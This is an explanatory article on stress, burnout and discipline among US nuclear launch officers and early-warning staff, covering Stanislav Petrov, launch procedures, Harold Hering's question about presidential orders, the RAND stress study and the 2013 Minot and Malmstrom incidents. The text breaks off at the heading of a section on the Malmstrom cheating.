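# Psychological stress on nuclear launch and early-warning staff: Stanislav Petrov, American launch officers, and human oversight of automated warnings

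## Who watches for an attack, who would launch, and what stress means here

The United States and Russia both run early-warning systems that use satellites, radars, computers and command posts to detect missile launches and report them up the chain of command. Both also keep land-based nuclear missiles on alert, with crews who would fire them on a valid order. Few people do this work, and nearly all of their shifts pass without incident, but occasionally a screen shows an attack that is not happening. The best-known false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, told his superiors that a satellite warning of American missiles was wrong. Analysts still argue over how much his judgement mattered. Military planners now face the related question of whether a person who checks a warning from an artificial intelligence system will catch its mistakes.

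Warning staff and launch crews do different jobs, though popular accounts often treat them as one. Warning staff look at sensor data and judge whether it shows an attack. Launch officers, or missileers, sit in an underground centre on alert duty (a shift during which the crew must be ready to carry out a launch order at once). They check that an order is genuine and obey it, and they have no part in judging the warning. Petrov was on the warning side, while the American officers who have spoken most about nuclear duty were missileers. Warning staff can err by believing a false alarm or dismissing a real attack, whereas a launch crew can err by fumbling the procedure, refusing a valid order, or launching without one. A finding about tired missileers therefore needs further argument before it can be applied to warning staff.

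### From the satellite to the president

The American network grew piecemeal from the 1950s. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Cortino and Murphy's *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026) describes the network's "always/never" requirement, that a launch order from the president must always get through and no weapon may ever go off without one.

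Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine within minutes of liftoff. Radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain then track the missile in mid-flight. Confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles is called dual phenomenology. Sunlight can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it produces no radar echo, so checking the radar can reveal the error. This check is much less effective against a fault in the computers that process data from both.

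The data flow to several places at once. NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command, assesses attacks on North America. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), near Omaha, directs the nuclear forces. The Pentagon has its own command centre. STRATCOM has released a redacted version of its 2011 instruction on missile warning, which makes it clearer what staff in these places do with the data, though newer rules may have replaced it. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, identifies three tasks in it. Detection means picking out a launch from a background that includes the aurora and solar glare. Discrimination means working out, from location and direction, whether the launch threatens anyone the United States cares about. Notification means telling the command centres.

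According to the instruction, staff can adjust the rate of mistaken reports, but the potential for them "can never be eliminated". For regional warning, where a short-range missile may land very soon after launch, commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed. Operators there normally have to take two separate actions to release a report, and in a crisis the site commander may cut that to one. For an attack on the United States itself, the standard is "unambiguous" information. The document uses that word so often that Hayes calls reliance on it "likely often misleading if not delusional". He also reports that staff at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado see between six and twenty missiles on a quiet shift, and can see hundreds in a day when there is a war somewhere. They therefore see real launches all the time, but almost never one aimed at their own country.

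In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), the late Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a persistent critic of quick launch, reconstructed how a large Russian attack would play out. The following times are his estimates, not an official schedule.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the rocket plume and the data reach NORAD, STRATCOM and the Pentagon |
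| 4 | Warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4 to 9 | On medium or high confidence, staff alert the president and call in advisers |
| 9 to 10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles and warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves his identity with a code |
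| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon sends the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews authenticate the order, unlock missiles and send launch signals |
| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

In that table, the warning teams have about three minutes from the first detection to their first statement of confidence, before any radar data is available. The president may already be on the line when data from the second kind of sensor arrives. Dual phenomenology therefore safeguards the final decision, but the first human judgement in the chain rests on satellite data alone.

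Nobody outside government can say precisely how long the president would have to decide. Blair's schedule for the procedure, which he described as "going to war by checklist", leaves about seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of less than ten. Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three at best, after subtracting the time staff need to establish that the attack is real. All of these estimates assume a missile from Russian territory, which takes around 30 minutes to arrive. A missile from a submarine near the coast might take half that, and Blair, quoted in Lewis's *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (2007), put the shortest flights at 12 minutes. On Blair's schedule, such a missile would land before the launch order went out.

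The US president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. He may consult others through an emergency conference, but he needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him.

### From the order to the keys

The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* follows a Cold War crew at Delta One, a launch centre in South Dakota that is now a museum. An alarm sounds and a coded message comes over the loudspeaker. The two officers check that the message is authentic. They open a small red safe above the deputy's panel, take a key each, strap themselves into their chairs and read the codes aloud. Then they turn their keys together. This takes less than five minutes, and the missiles need another half hour to reach their targets.

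At Delta One the two key switches were 12 feet apart, so one officer could not turn both. This enforced the two-person rule, which requires at least two qualified people at any task that could lead to the use of a weapon. Each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

The twelve feet between the officers' keys would not stop two officers who agreed to act together. A launch therefore also needed a second "vote", a matching command from another launch centre or from an airborne command post, so a rogue crew would have needed accomplices elsewhere. This principle still applies. In *Death from below* (2025), a correspondent who tried the procedure in a simulator at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming reported that each officer turns two keys or levers and that at least two underground capsules have to act in unison.

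The same article notes that the redundancy also prevents any individual from blocking a launch. If one launch centre falls silent, other centres or an aircraft can act instead. Eurasia Review's *Simulated Launch Tests Validate Land-Based U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* describes a September 2026 exercise in which operators aboard a Navy E-6B sent test commands to missile silos in Montana. Commanders said they were worried about damage to the launch centres, but the arrangement would work equally well if a crew refused to launch, so a doubtful missileer cannot be relied on to stop a mistaken war.

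Missileers have little basis for doubting the warning behind a launch order. They can check that the order is genuine, but not whether the warning was true. An Air Force spokesman told The Christian Science Monitor, for its article *Deep underground, missileers watch over America's nuclear weapons*, that crews receive no specific details about their targets when the order comes.

### When the order could come

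How much a country relies on its warning staff depends on when it is prepared to fire. Launch on warning means launching after sensors report an attack and before any warhead has exploded. Launch under attack means launching after the first confirmed explosions, while the attack is still under way. Deep second strike means absorbing the attack and then retaliating with whatever survives.

During the Cold War, the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both launch on warning and launch under attack as a launch before the first warhead arrives, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified records. Lewis also uses launch under attack in that sense. Soviet usage was stricter. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) published notes by Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s, in which the term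 closest to launch under attack requires that some warheads have already landed. Under launch on warning, a false alarm can lead straight to a real launch. Under either of the other postures, the leadership waits for explosions, which a false alarm does not produce.

The United States has kept the option to launch on warning without promising to use it. A Reagan-era directive stated that the country would not "rely on" launch on warning in an irrevocable manner, but would leave Soviet planners unsure. Blair recalled practising it a hundred times as a launch officer between 1972 and 1974. The Congressional Research Service points out that a president could also wait, since submarines might survive an attack and bombers could leave their bases early. Podvig (2025) recounts in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Soviet planners chose the deep second strike around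 1970 and began moving towards launch under attack in the early 1980s.

### The American crews today

The United States deploys 400 Minuteman III missiles across 450 silos on the Great Plains, with 45 launch centres to control them. With two officers in each centre, about 90 people are on duty underground at any moment. They are usually lieutenants and captains in their twenties. *Death from below* describes a typical pattern of one 24-hour shift every three days, with the two officers taking turns to sleep and work. They leave personal electronic devices outside the launch centre. In quiet hours they stream television, send messages through a computer on the surface, or study for postgraduate degrees.

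American missile launch officers work with equipment older than they are. General Stephen Davis (2026), in *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*, told a Senate subcommittee that the Minuteman III had been on alert for 55 years and that 410 ageing problems could affect its availability. Its replacement, Sentinel, was due to enter service in 2030 but may not do so until 2038. Davis also reported that 98 per cent of the missile force was mission capable, but this figure does not measure the state of the crews.

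### What stress means, and how anyone would measure it

"Stress" covers at least three things here. Acute stress is the short reaction to a sudden threat, such as a siren in a warning centre, in which the heart speeds up, stress hormones rise, and attention shifts to the danger. Chronic stress is strain that builds over months or years, for example from broken sleep or from inspections that can end a career. Burnout comes from work and leaves a person exhausted, cynical and feeling ineffective. Evidence of one condition is weak evidence of another, because a badly burned-out officer can still react quickly to an alarm and a contented one can panic.

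Researchers usually measure stress through interviews and questionnaires. The best-known questionnaire for burnout, the Maslach Burnout Inventory, scores exhaustion, cynicism and effectiveness separately. Self-report is the only direct way to learn what a person feels, but answers are easy to distort. Missileers have a reason to distort theirs, because the Air Force checks their mental fitness and can take them off nuclear duty. Physical measures such as heart rate or cortisol (a hormone that rises under stress) are harder to fake. They work best for acute stress, though fear and excitement raise the heart rate in much the same way.

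A third kind of evidence is performance, such as missed signals, slow reactions and errors in a simulator. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* quotes STRATCOM's measure for launch forces, which is the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out. A crew could score perfectly on this measure while under severe strain. The last kind of evidence is conduct records, which include disciplinary cases, failed inspections and decertification (the removal of a person's permission to do nuclear duty). These show behaviour that commanders noticed and chose to write down. A rise in these records may mean that crews are getting worse or that inspectors are looking harder.

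Little of this is visible to outsiders. STRATCOM redacted the ten measures it uses to grade regional warning from the 2011 instruction before releasing it, and Hayes found no current public count of how many events staff detect and dismiss each day. One of Blair's studies of command and control, written for a congressional research office, was classified so highly that the National Security Archive could not locate a copy. The public evidence is mostly memoirs, press reports, inspection findings and a few small surveys. Memoirists are self-selected, and a survey of a few dozen volunteers cannot show how common a problem is across a force.

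The Soviet record is even thinner. Podvig describes documentary evidence about accidents as virtually nonexistent and relies on semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews, although he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. But Soviet watch officers' own recollections are almost the only evidence of what they felt during these events.

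## What American launch officers have said about the duty

American launch officers have left a much fuller account of their work than Soviet watch officers. The Air Force has periodically let reporters into its launch centres since the 1970s, and the National Park Service has recorded retired crew members' accounts for its missile museum in South Dakota. Officers who served fifty years apart describe much the same shifts and drills, but they disagree about whether the work troubled them.

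Serving officers risk their jobs by admitting serious doubt, and they usually meet reporters on the Air Force's terms. Retired officers can speak freely, but they may be recalling events from decades earlier, and those with a cause to promote are more likely to talk to journalists. Interviews don't provide measurements like the burnout scores that the research organisation RAND later collected from missile crews, but they are still the best guide to how officers explain the strain to themselves.

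### Boredom and time away from home

Almost everyone mentions the boredom. Smith (1988), in *Nuclear missile crew have a weird job*, followed a Minuteman III crew at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota, where the average launch officer was 24. Lieutenant Colonel Gerald Goff, a senior officer there, called the work "boring as the dickens" and said the hardest part of an ordinary day was staying awake. David Blackhurst had flown over North Vietnam before he became a Minuteman crew commander at Ellsworth Air Force Base, South Dakota, in 1974. In the National Park Service's 1999 interview, *David Blackhurst*, he recalled that new crews took the job very seriously but after a while spoke of "hours and hours of sheer boredom punctuated by seconds of panic". Soldiers and pilots have used versions of that line for generations, so it may reflect how crews liked to talk more than how often they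 panicked. In Cold War Conversations' *The Keys to Armageddon*, Jim, a former Minuteman officer, recalled a specific false alarm, which began when one team left a training tape of an attack on top of a cabinet and the next team loaded it.

The hours alone would be tiring. In the first years of Minuteman, according to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile*, a crew's shift lasted 36 to 40 hours, alternating eight to twelve hours underground with rest upstairs. By 1988, crews at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana stood a 24-hour alert eight times a month. Air Force Magazine's *On Alert* (1988) estimated that briefings and driving brought their time away from home to sixteen days a month. Wilderman's *Behind Blast Doors*, an account of life at Delta One, gives about 300 alerts for a four-year tour, or roughly ten months underground.

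Some officers disagreed that the duty was boring. In June 1987 a television crew interviewed Lieutenant Michael Luft and Captain Jeff Robles at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1987). They worked with the Peacekeeper, or MX, a newer missile that carried more warheads than Minuteman. Luft said he could use quiet hours to study for a master's degree or prepare for the next evaluation. Robles said he had never felt that he was waiting for a warning that would never come. But both were instructors, and they said they stood two alerts a month while an ordinary crew member stood eight. Colonel Edward Burchfield of the Malmstrom wing also doubted that crews were bored. He thought crews in 1988 had a harder time than his own generation because messages arrived constantly and the ageing equipment kept breaking down.

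Absence from home troubled officers. NPR's *Welcome To The Nuclear Command Bunker* (2014) reports that Captain Joseph Shannon, who controlled ten Minuteman III missiles from a launch centre in Nebraska, had missed his daughter's recitals, and that his deputy, Lieutenant Raj Bansal, had spent holidays underground. This was partly a staffing problem, because the Air Force had until recently kept crews to a minimum and officers often had to take extra shifts. The ban on phones and personal computers isolates them further from their families. First Lieutenant Eian Castonguay, a serving Minuteman III officer at Malmstrom, says in EIN Presswire's *Inside the Capsule* that his niece was born while he was on alert, without his knowing. That piece is an undated press release full of praise for the duty, which makes its admission that many missileers did not choose the field more convincing.

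Several officers also felt that their work went unnoticed. AP's *Nuclear Missileers*, reported from around Minot, North Dakota, describes crews who feel underappreciated in a military that turned its attention elsewhere long ago. Bansal's friends asked him why he complained when he didn't really do anything. Wendy McNiel, who served at Ellsworth in 1991 and 1992, called alert duty "very much an invisible thankless job" in the National Park Service's *Wendy McNiel*. But missiles had been her first career choice, and she remembered her first day as both exciting and frightening, because the lights on the panel represented real weapons and she wanted that responsibility.

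### Tests, mistakes and fitting in

First Lieutenant Chris Harrington commanded a Minuteman II crew at Malmstrom in 1988. He told Air Force Magazine that the job was stressful because "you're always under the microscope", and that any mistake would involve nuclear missiles. His account combined two different fears, of making a dangerous mistake with a weapon and of making a small mistake in front of an examiner.

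The second was much more likely to come true. Crews spent hours in a simulator, where instructors set them problems they would rarely meet in the field. One training officer said that a person could stand 300 alerts without having to replace a circuit breaker. At least once a year, each crew went through an exhaustive evaluation. Until about 1988, the examiners gave a percentage score, and anything below 90 was a fail. Missile crews helped to get this changed to pass or fail. A squadron commander explained that the Air Force needed to know whether crews could fight the war, not whether they were "97.7 percent perfect".

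Testing could also be a source of satisfaction. When the interviewer asked Robles whether he was proud of his job, he talked about a plaque. Inspectors had just given the F.E. Warren crews their best results in ten years or more, and the wing's leaders had announced the results that morning. An officer who does well under constant testing may come to enjoy it, but Robles may not be typical, because officers who do badly are less likely to become instructors and be interviewed on television.

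Women also had to show that they belonged on missile crews. They began standing alerts on the Titan II, an older missile, in 1978. A fifteen-month trial found that they did as well as men overall, according to the Warren ICBM and Heritage Museum's *Women Join the Missile Force*. Men did better in emergency war order exercises, and women in standardised evaluations. Strategic Air Command (SAC), the forerunner of STRATCOM, still kept women off Minuteman for several more years.

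Linda Aldrich served three years on Titan II at Little Rock, Arkansas, before moving to Minuteman II at Whiteman Air Force Base, Missouri, in the mid-1980s. She told the Space Force Association's *Linda Aldrich* that six women went there "to open the door". In an interview with the U.S. Air Force she recalled "a lot of bias that pushed back against us". The bias seems to have eased quickly, at least in some places. Ellsworth's first mixed crew went on alert in August 1989, and the National Park Service quotes a woman who served there two years later as saying she met no bias at all. More recent difficulties are practical. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *20th Air Force Women Inspire, Lead Future of Nuclear Enterprise* reports that commanders have set aside private places for nursing mothers on alert, but only certain breast pumps are approved for use in a launch centre.

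### The thought of launching

Second Lieutenant Kate McGraw, a deputy on a Minuteman II crew at Malmstrom in 1988, said the possibility of launching was "always in the back of your mind". She said she would rather help defend the country than sit at home wondering whether an attack was coming. Bansal thought everybody considered that possibility when they took the job, since they ate most of their meals on alert beside the keys and switches.

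Lieutenant Mike Miller, the 24-year-old deputy whom Smith met at Grand Forks, found the decision to launch no harder than an infantryman's. He said that both meant taking human life, and that the point of the missiles was to prevent that. He couldn't think of anyone who would be unable to turn the key. Luft told his interviewer that an ordinary alert was "pretty much a day at work", and that only certain exercises raised the tension. Robles and his wife had discussed what would happen if the launch message came while he was underground, and whether his job was a good thing. She supported him, although the family lived on a base that the Soviet Union was sure to target. He guessed that at least 95 per cent of crew wives felt as she did.

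These men all believed in deterrence, the idea that an enemy will not attack if it is certain of retaliation. This belief allows an officer to see readiness to kill as a way of preventing killing. Shannon used it to answer the complaint that missileers do nothing, since in his view the missiles were working every day that nobody attacked. Second Lieutenant Willie Jones, then serving at Minot, told Prairie Public (2024) that the job had given him a broader view of global security and of the part deterrence plays in diplomacy. Deterrence explains why a crew should be ready to launch, but it doesn't explain what to do once deterrence has failed. In the Los Angeles Times' *'Peace Through Deterrence' in Underground Bunkers* (1988), Lieutenant Aaron Wilkins at F.E. Warren was asked what he would do after all his missiles had gone. "I don't know. It hasn't happened," he replied. He supposed the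 crew would await further orders.

Other officers got by through not thinking about it, and the equipment made that easier. Each missile appeared on Bansal's console as a small rectangle. After eighty-odd alerts, he said, "you kind of lose sight of what it actually is". Shannon said no emotion came into it underground, and that it would be totally different if they were on the surface and could see things happening. Vocabulary did similar work at Whiteman. A veteran of that missile field wrote in National Catholic Reporter's *Babysitting 'Pale Pinto'* that military jargon kept the meaning of the job "at arm's length", though it did not keep nuclear war out of people's nightmares. (The writer need not have been a launch officer, since security and maintenance staff used the same terms.)

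Crews also joked about the duty. At the launch centre that NPR visited, they had painted Mario, the video-game plumber, beside a mushroom cloud at the bottom of the lift shaft. In Blackhurst's day, crews joked about the escape tube, a sand-filled pipe that was supposed to lead up from the capsule to within ten or fifteen feet of the surface. They hoped the sand was loose and that a nuclear burst would not turn it to glass. Malmstrom crews in 1988 kept a notebook for cartoons and complaints called the "Captain's Log", which Air Force Magazine described as a pressure vent. Their successors have covered the capsule walls with notes and drawings that go back to the 1990s.

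The same work alarmed Bruce Blair, whose schedule of a launch decision appears above. He was responsible for ten Minuteman II missiles between 1972 and 1974, with backup responsibility for forty more, and the National Park Service notes that the shifts gave him ample time to wonder when he might have to fire them. According to Reuters' *From bomb silo to big screen, an anti-nuclear quest* (2011), he worried about sloppy safeguards and reflex obedience. He told Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017) that training had conditioned crews "almost like a Pavlovian dog". Luft had made much the same point as a boast, saying that launching would be "second nature for us" and would involve no discussion.

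Blair also claimed to have found a way to launch missiles without authorisation. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum repeats this claim in Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), but he puts the number of missiles at 200 in one passage and 150 in another. He also calls Blair a wing commander, a post far above a young launch officer's. Blair may well have found a weakness, but the article is a poor source for how many missiles it affected.

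Nobody knows how calm the serving officers would stay if they received a real order. The best-known claim that an American crew received one by mistake, on Okinawa in 1962, is disputed. Serving officers had also been screened during training. Captain Steve Wagner told the Los Angeles Times that trainees watched films about Hiroshima and then signed a statement, and signed another after their first practice key turn. Steve Jonak, who trained at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, described the form in The Kirkwood Call's *They did what* (2011) as a pledge to launch on a valid presidential order. He had to leave the school about two weeks before the end. Goff said that few officers, if any, ever quit over doubts about the work, but these officers had already agreed to do it, and most did not sign up for a second tour.

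### Harold Hering's question

Major Harold Hering, the most famous officer to express doubts about the duty, never stood an alert. He had spent most of his career in the Air Rescue Service, flying helicopters under fire in Vietnam to pick up downed pilots. In 1973, when the Air Force was moving pilots his age to desk jobs, he chose missiles because he wanted to stay near the front line. He went to Vandenberg for training and expected promotion to lieutenant colonel.

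Hering told Radiolab that he was "very satisfied" with the checks on crews. These included the two-person rule and a pistol for each officer in case the other tried to force a launch. A few weeks into the course, a class discussion turned to pre-emptive strikes, in which the United States would fire first. Hering noticed that his instructors had described elaborate checks on the people who carry out a launch order but none on the president who gives it. After class, he privately asked the instructor what safeguard there was against a president making a crazy decision. The instructor told him to put the question in writing.

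Retellings have made the officer's question blunter than it was in the letter he wrote at the time, which he read aloud to Radiolab. In Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, he asks how he can know that a launch order "came from a sane president". In the letter, he doubts whether he might one day have to launch on "an invalid, unlawful order". He wrote that he would turn his key if ordered, but with "a conflict of conscience", because he would have to place blind faith in one man, whose health, personality and politics might affect the decision. The codes in a launch centre can show whether an order is authentic, but not whether it is lawful or whether the president is sane, which are separate questions.

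About six days before graduation, the Air Force pulled Hering out of the course. Superior officers told him to have more faith in the country's leaders and said he had no "need to know" the answer, which is the military's usual test for releasing secret information. By his account, a military judge offered to tear up the question and forget the matter, but Hering still wanted an answer. He wrote to members of Congress and the president without success, then asked for a transfer to other work. Instead, the Air Force withheld his promotion, stopped his flying and took away his top-secret clearance. It also permanently disqualified him from its human reliability programme, which governed who could work with nuclear weapons. When his appeals ran out after about two years, it ordered him to retire.

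The New York Times ran a short item about the case. Rosenbaum read it and spent three years investigating nuclear command, which led to his article *The Subterranean World of The Bomb* (Harper's Magazine, 1978). He visited SAC's underground war room near Omaha and then a launch centre, where he turned a key in a test console. He is not a neutral witness, because he later wrote a book, dedicated to Hering, urging anyone who holds a launch key never to turn it.

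General Russell Dougherty, who commanded SAC, made the case against Hering in a statement that Radiolab later found. Dougherty said he had examined the record thoroughly and that Hering had repeatedly agreed to turn his key, but always on a condition, such as that he thought the order legal or was convinced that launching was morally necessary. By this account, Hering was reserving the right to decide for himself whether to launch. When Radiolab's reporter read him the statement, Hering, by then 81, said it was false and that he had never used those words. The hearing transcript could settle whether he had, but the historian Alex Wellerstein, who advised the programme, had not seen the Air Force's side of the case and was still seeking access to it. The letter supports Hering because it puts no condition on obeying. But it also states a conflict of conscience, which a general in charge of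 a thousand missiles understandably read as a warning.

Dougherty's complaint rested on an argument about deterrence. Sonya McMullen, a missileer from 1997 to 2001, told Radiolab that the threat works only if the other side believes in it. Wellerstein applied this to the crews, saying that the threat loses credibility if people at the bottom may make up their own minds. This is a strong argument for giving crews no veto, but one major's scruples could hardly have weakened the threat by themselves, because other centres were ready to act for a crew that refused. The Air Force had more reason to fear that others might follow his example.

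Hering said in his defence that he had never asked for a veto. He told the board of inquiry that an officer's oath required him to carry out only lawful orders, and that he could not know when he turned the key whether he was keeping it. He said he needed to know "because I am a human being". He wanted assurance that a check on the president existed, so that launch officers could act with a clear conscience. But an assurance given in a classroom would not have told him, on the day, whether the check had worked. The more serious problem was that the Air Force had no such assurance to give, because nobody can overrule the president, as William Perry, Secretary of Defense from 1994 to 1997, confirmed to Radiolab.

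In the summer of 1974, a year after Hering raised his question, President Nixon was drinking heavily and facing removal over Watergate. He told two members of Congress that he could pick up a telephone and 60 million people would be dead in 20 minutes. James Schlesinger, his Secretary of Defense, reportedly sent word that anyone who received an unusual order from the president should check with him first. If so, one of the most senior people in the chain of command shared Hering's concern and improvised a safeguard that was not in the rules.

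Hering became a long-haul lorry driver and later a counsellor for the Salvation Army, and he volunteered on a suicide hotline. He told Rosenbaum that he had thought his actions proper "but felt shame", and for years he avoided military facilities he was entitled to use. He said he would ask the question again, but that perhaps he had not been a good match for the job. His distress came from losing his career, so it is evidence of how dissent affected an officer, but weak evidence of the strain of alert duty.

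### What commanders have said about illegal orders

In November 2017 General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, publicly answered part of Hering's question at a security conference in Halifax, Canada (Insinna 2017, *Head of US nuke operations would push back on illegal launch order*). "We're not stupid people," Hyten said. If the president gave him an illegal order, he would tell the president it was illegal, the president would ask what would be legal, and the military would come up with other options.

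This is consistent with what Perry said, because Perry was describing who has the authority to order a launch and Hyten was describing how he would treat an illegal order. But in the conversation Hyten described, the president accepts the objection, and that conversation can happen only if the president consults him and there is time to talk. On Blair's schedule for a Russian attack, the STRATCOM commander has about a minute to brief the president. An American first strike, which was what had alarmed Hering, would probably allow longer. A general can object only to an order he recognises as illegal, and a reckless or deluded president might well give a legal one.

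None of this gives the crews any more information. Wellerstein guesses that if anyone may question the president, it is only someone within a couple of steps of him in the chain of command, perhaps the Secretary of Defense. When an order reaches a launch centre, the officers there have to assume that someone above them asked the right questions.

Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey proposed a bill that would require Congress to declare war before any nuclear first strike. Lieu said it would have applied equally to Hillary Clinton, whom he had expected to win the 2016 election. McMullen, a former missileer, liked the idea of a check when Radiolab described the bill to her, but she worried that an adversary would see it as a reason for doubt. She called weighing the two a dilemma.

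## Burnout, cheating and discipline in the American missile force

The serving officers quoted above complained more about hours, absence and examiners than about the thought of nuclear war. Major General Michael Carey, who commanded the 20th Air Force, which runs all three missile bases, worried that his people got into trouble more often than the rest of the service. In late 2012 the Air Force gave RAND 90 days to investigate it, and the resulting study quantified the officers' complaints. The Associated Press obtained a draft and reported in November 2013 that launch officers were suffering from "burnout", in a story that CBS News ran as *Troubles with U.S. nuke program run deep*.

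### What RAND measured

RAND eventually published the full study as *Identifying Key Workplace Stressors Affecting Twentieth Air Force* (Hardison, Rhodes and colleagues, 2014). It describes 30 discussion groups across the three bases, with 112 military staff and 15 spouses. The staff also filled in a ten-item questionnaire on how often they felt, for example, tired, hopeless or trapped, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). RAND counted an average of 4 or more as burnout. The questionnaire is shorter than the Maslach inventory and gives a single score, so it can't show whether someone is mainly exhausted or mainly cynical.

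| Group | People | Job stress (1–7) | Burnout (1–7) | "I enjoy my job" (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch officers | 13 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Junior security troops | 20 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Mid-level security troops | 17 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Security lieutenants | 11 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Squadron leaders, security and maintenance | 19 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Junior maintenance staff | 9 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
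| Maintenance team chiefs | 8 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Facility managers | 9 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Chefs | 5 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 1.8 |

Launch officers gave their jobs the highest stress rating of any group, but stressful jobs did not always go with burnout. Maintenance team chiefs rated their work 5.0 for stress, yet they enjoyed it and had a low burnout score. Hardison and colleagues suggest that liking a job may protect people from the effects of stress. Burnout could equally make people less likely to report enjoying their jobs, and researchers can't tell which explanation is right from a questionnaire that people fill in once.

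Before showing anyone a list of topics, the researchers asked what people worried about most at work and what they would change. Twelve of the 13 launch officers wrote about leadership or the culture of the force, and 11 wrote about staff shortages. Only two explicitly mentioned stress. None of the main themes RAND drew from the answers was about the prospect of firing the missiles. Launch officers might have kept such thoughts out of a study their own commander had sponsored, but they readily criticised that commander's organisation.

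The schedule explains some of this. With briefings and driving, a 24-hour alert took about 32 hours, after which crews had 12 hours of compulsory rest. Most officers stood eight alerts a month and had to fit three classroom sessions, a test and a simulator session between alerts. Preparing for a big inspection could add months of work. During one of RAND's visits, commanders called a stand-down, a halt to normal work, because of a suicide attempt the night before. Some staff had to come in for it on their day off, and they told the researchers that losing days off was one of the things that wore them down.

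Participants also thought the force rewarded the wrong people. Hard workers stayed in the missile field to cover the gaps, while someone who got into trouble might be sent to another base, which many of the hard workers wanted. One participant said, "We don't care if things go properly. We just don't want to get in ..."

These figures come from very few people. If two of the 13 launch officers had scored 2.5 instead of 5.5, the group's average would have fallen below 4. All of them were volunteers, and at F.E. Warren the invitations went out only the day before. That may have attracted officers with a grievance or missed the most tired ones, who might not have wanted to give up a free afternoon. RAND also had no comparison group, such as young officers on shift work elsewhere in the Air Force, so the scores can't show that missile duty was worse than other hard jobs. The complaints are better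 evidence than the scores because people at three bases hundreds of miles apart made much the same ones. Hardison told the AP that the findings needed to be confirmed in a larger sample.

The Air Force replied through its spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel John Sheets, that it already had larger samples. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that one survey had more than 3,500 participants and another more than 7,000, and that morale at the missile bases was "comparable to the Air Force average". Larger samples are an advantage, but RAND had looked at recent surveys of the same kind and reported that some aspects of morale were lower than in the Air Force as a whole. People in the discussion groups also said they did not feel free to speak when their leaders were asking. Carey's statements show that official assurances about morale can be unreliable. He told the AP that morale at Minot was "not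 bad". The next month, according to an inspector general's report that the Center for Public Integrity quotes, he told companions on an official trip to Moscow that his group "had the worst morale". The Air Force removed him over his behaviour on that trip.

### The court-martial figures

The AP also reported that the missile force's court-martial rate was 129 per cent above that of the whole Air Force in 2011 and 145 per cent above it in 2012. Its rate of administrative punishment was 29 and 23 per cent higher in those years. The Center for Public Integrity later misread the doubled court-martial rate as one "among missileers", but it covers everyone in the force, including guards and mechanics. At Malmstrom, about 190 of some 3,300 people were launch officers.

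The comparison is rough even for the force as a whole. Hardison and colleagues point out that part of the jump in courts-martial came from one large case against a ring dealing in Spice, a synthetic drug. Missile bases also have many people on their first tour, and young people get into trouble more often. Commanders who work around nuclear weapons may also punish things that other commanders overlook. RAND had no time to adjust for any of this. But it also noted that the Air Force had screened many of these people for reliability before they worked with the weapons, so even an average rate of misconduct would have been disappointing.

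### Minot, 2013

In April 2013 the 91st Missile Wing at Minot took a group of launch officers off alert and put them through weeks of retraining after its crews received a poor but passing grade in an inspection. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* and the AP's list of incidents in the Daily Herald's *Reported troubles in the nuclear force* both give the number of officers as 19, while the Center for Public Integrity gives 17.

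Lieutenant Colonel Jay Folds, a senior officer in the wing, explained the decision to his crews in an email that soon leaked. He wrote that there was "such rot in the crew force" that officers from other bases would have to stand alerts at Minot. He told the crews to turn off their televisions, improve their test performance and "crush any rules violators". He also told them to stop questioning orders and to stop leaving the blast door open while one of them slept, a habit that former launch officers describe as common.

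The faults Folds set out to correct were real, since an open blast door makes the launch centre easier to attack. But he responded with more scrutiny and more pressure on test results, which crews had told RAND a few weeks earlier were exhausting them. His response also created more work for officers at the other bases, who had to cover the gaps.

The wing at Malmstrom then failed a safety and security inspection in August 2013, and nine days later the head of its security forces lost his job. When inspectors returned in October, the wing's commander, Colonel Robert Stanley, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that his people were "walking out with a perfect score". By then, some of his launch officers had been sharing test answers for almost two years.

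### The cheating at Malmstrom

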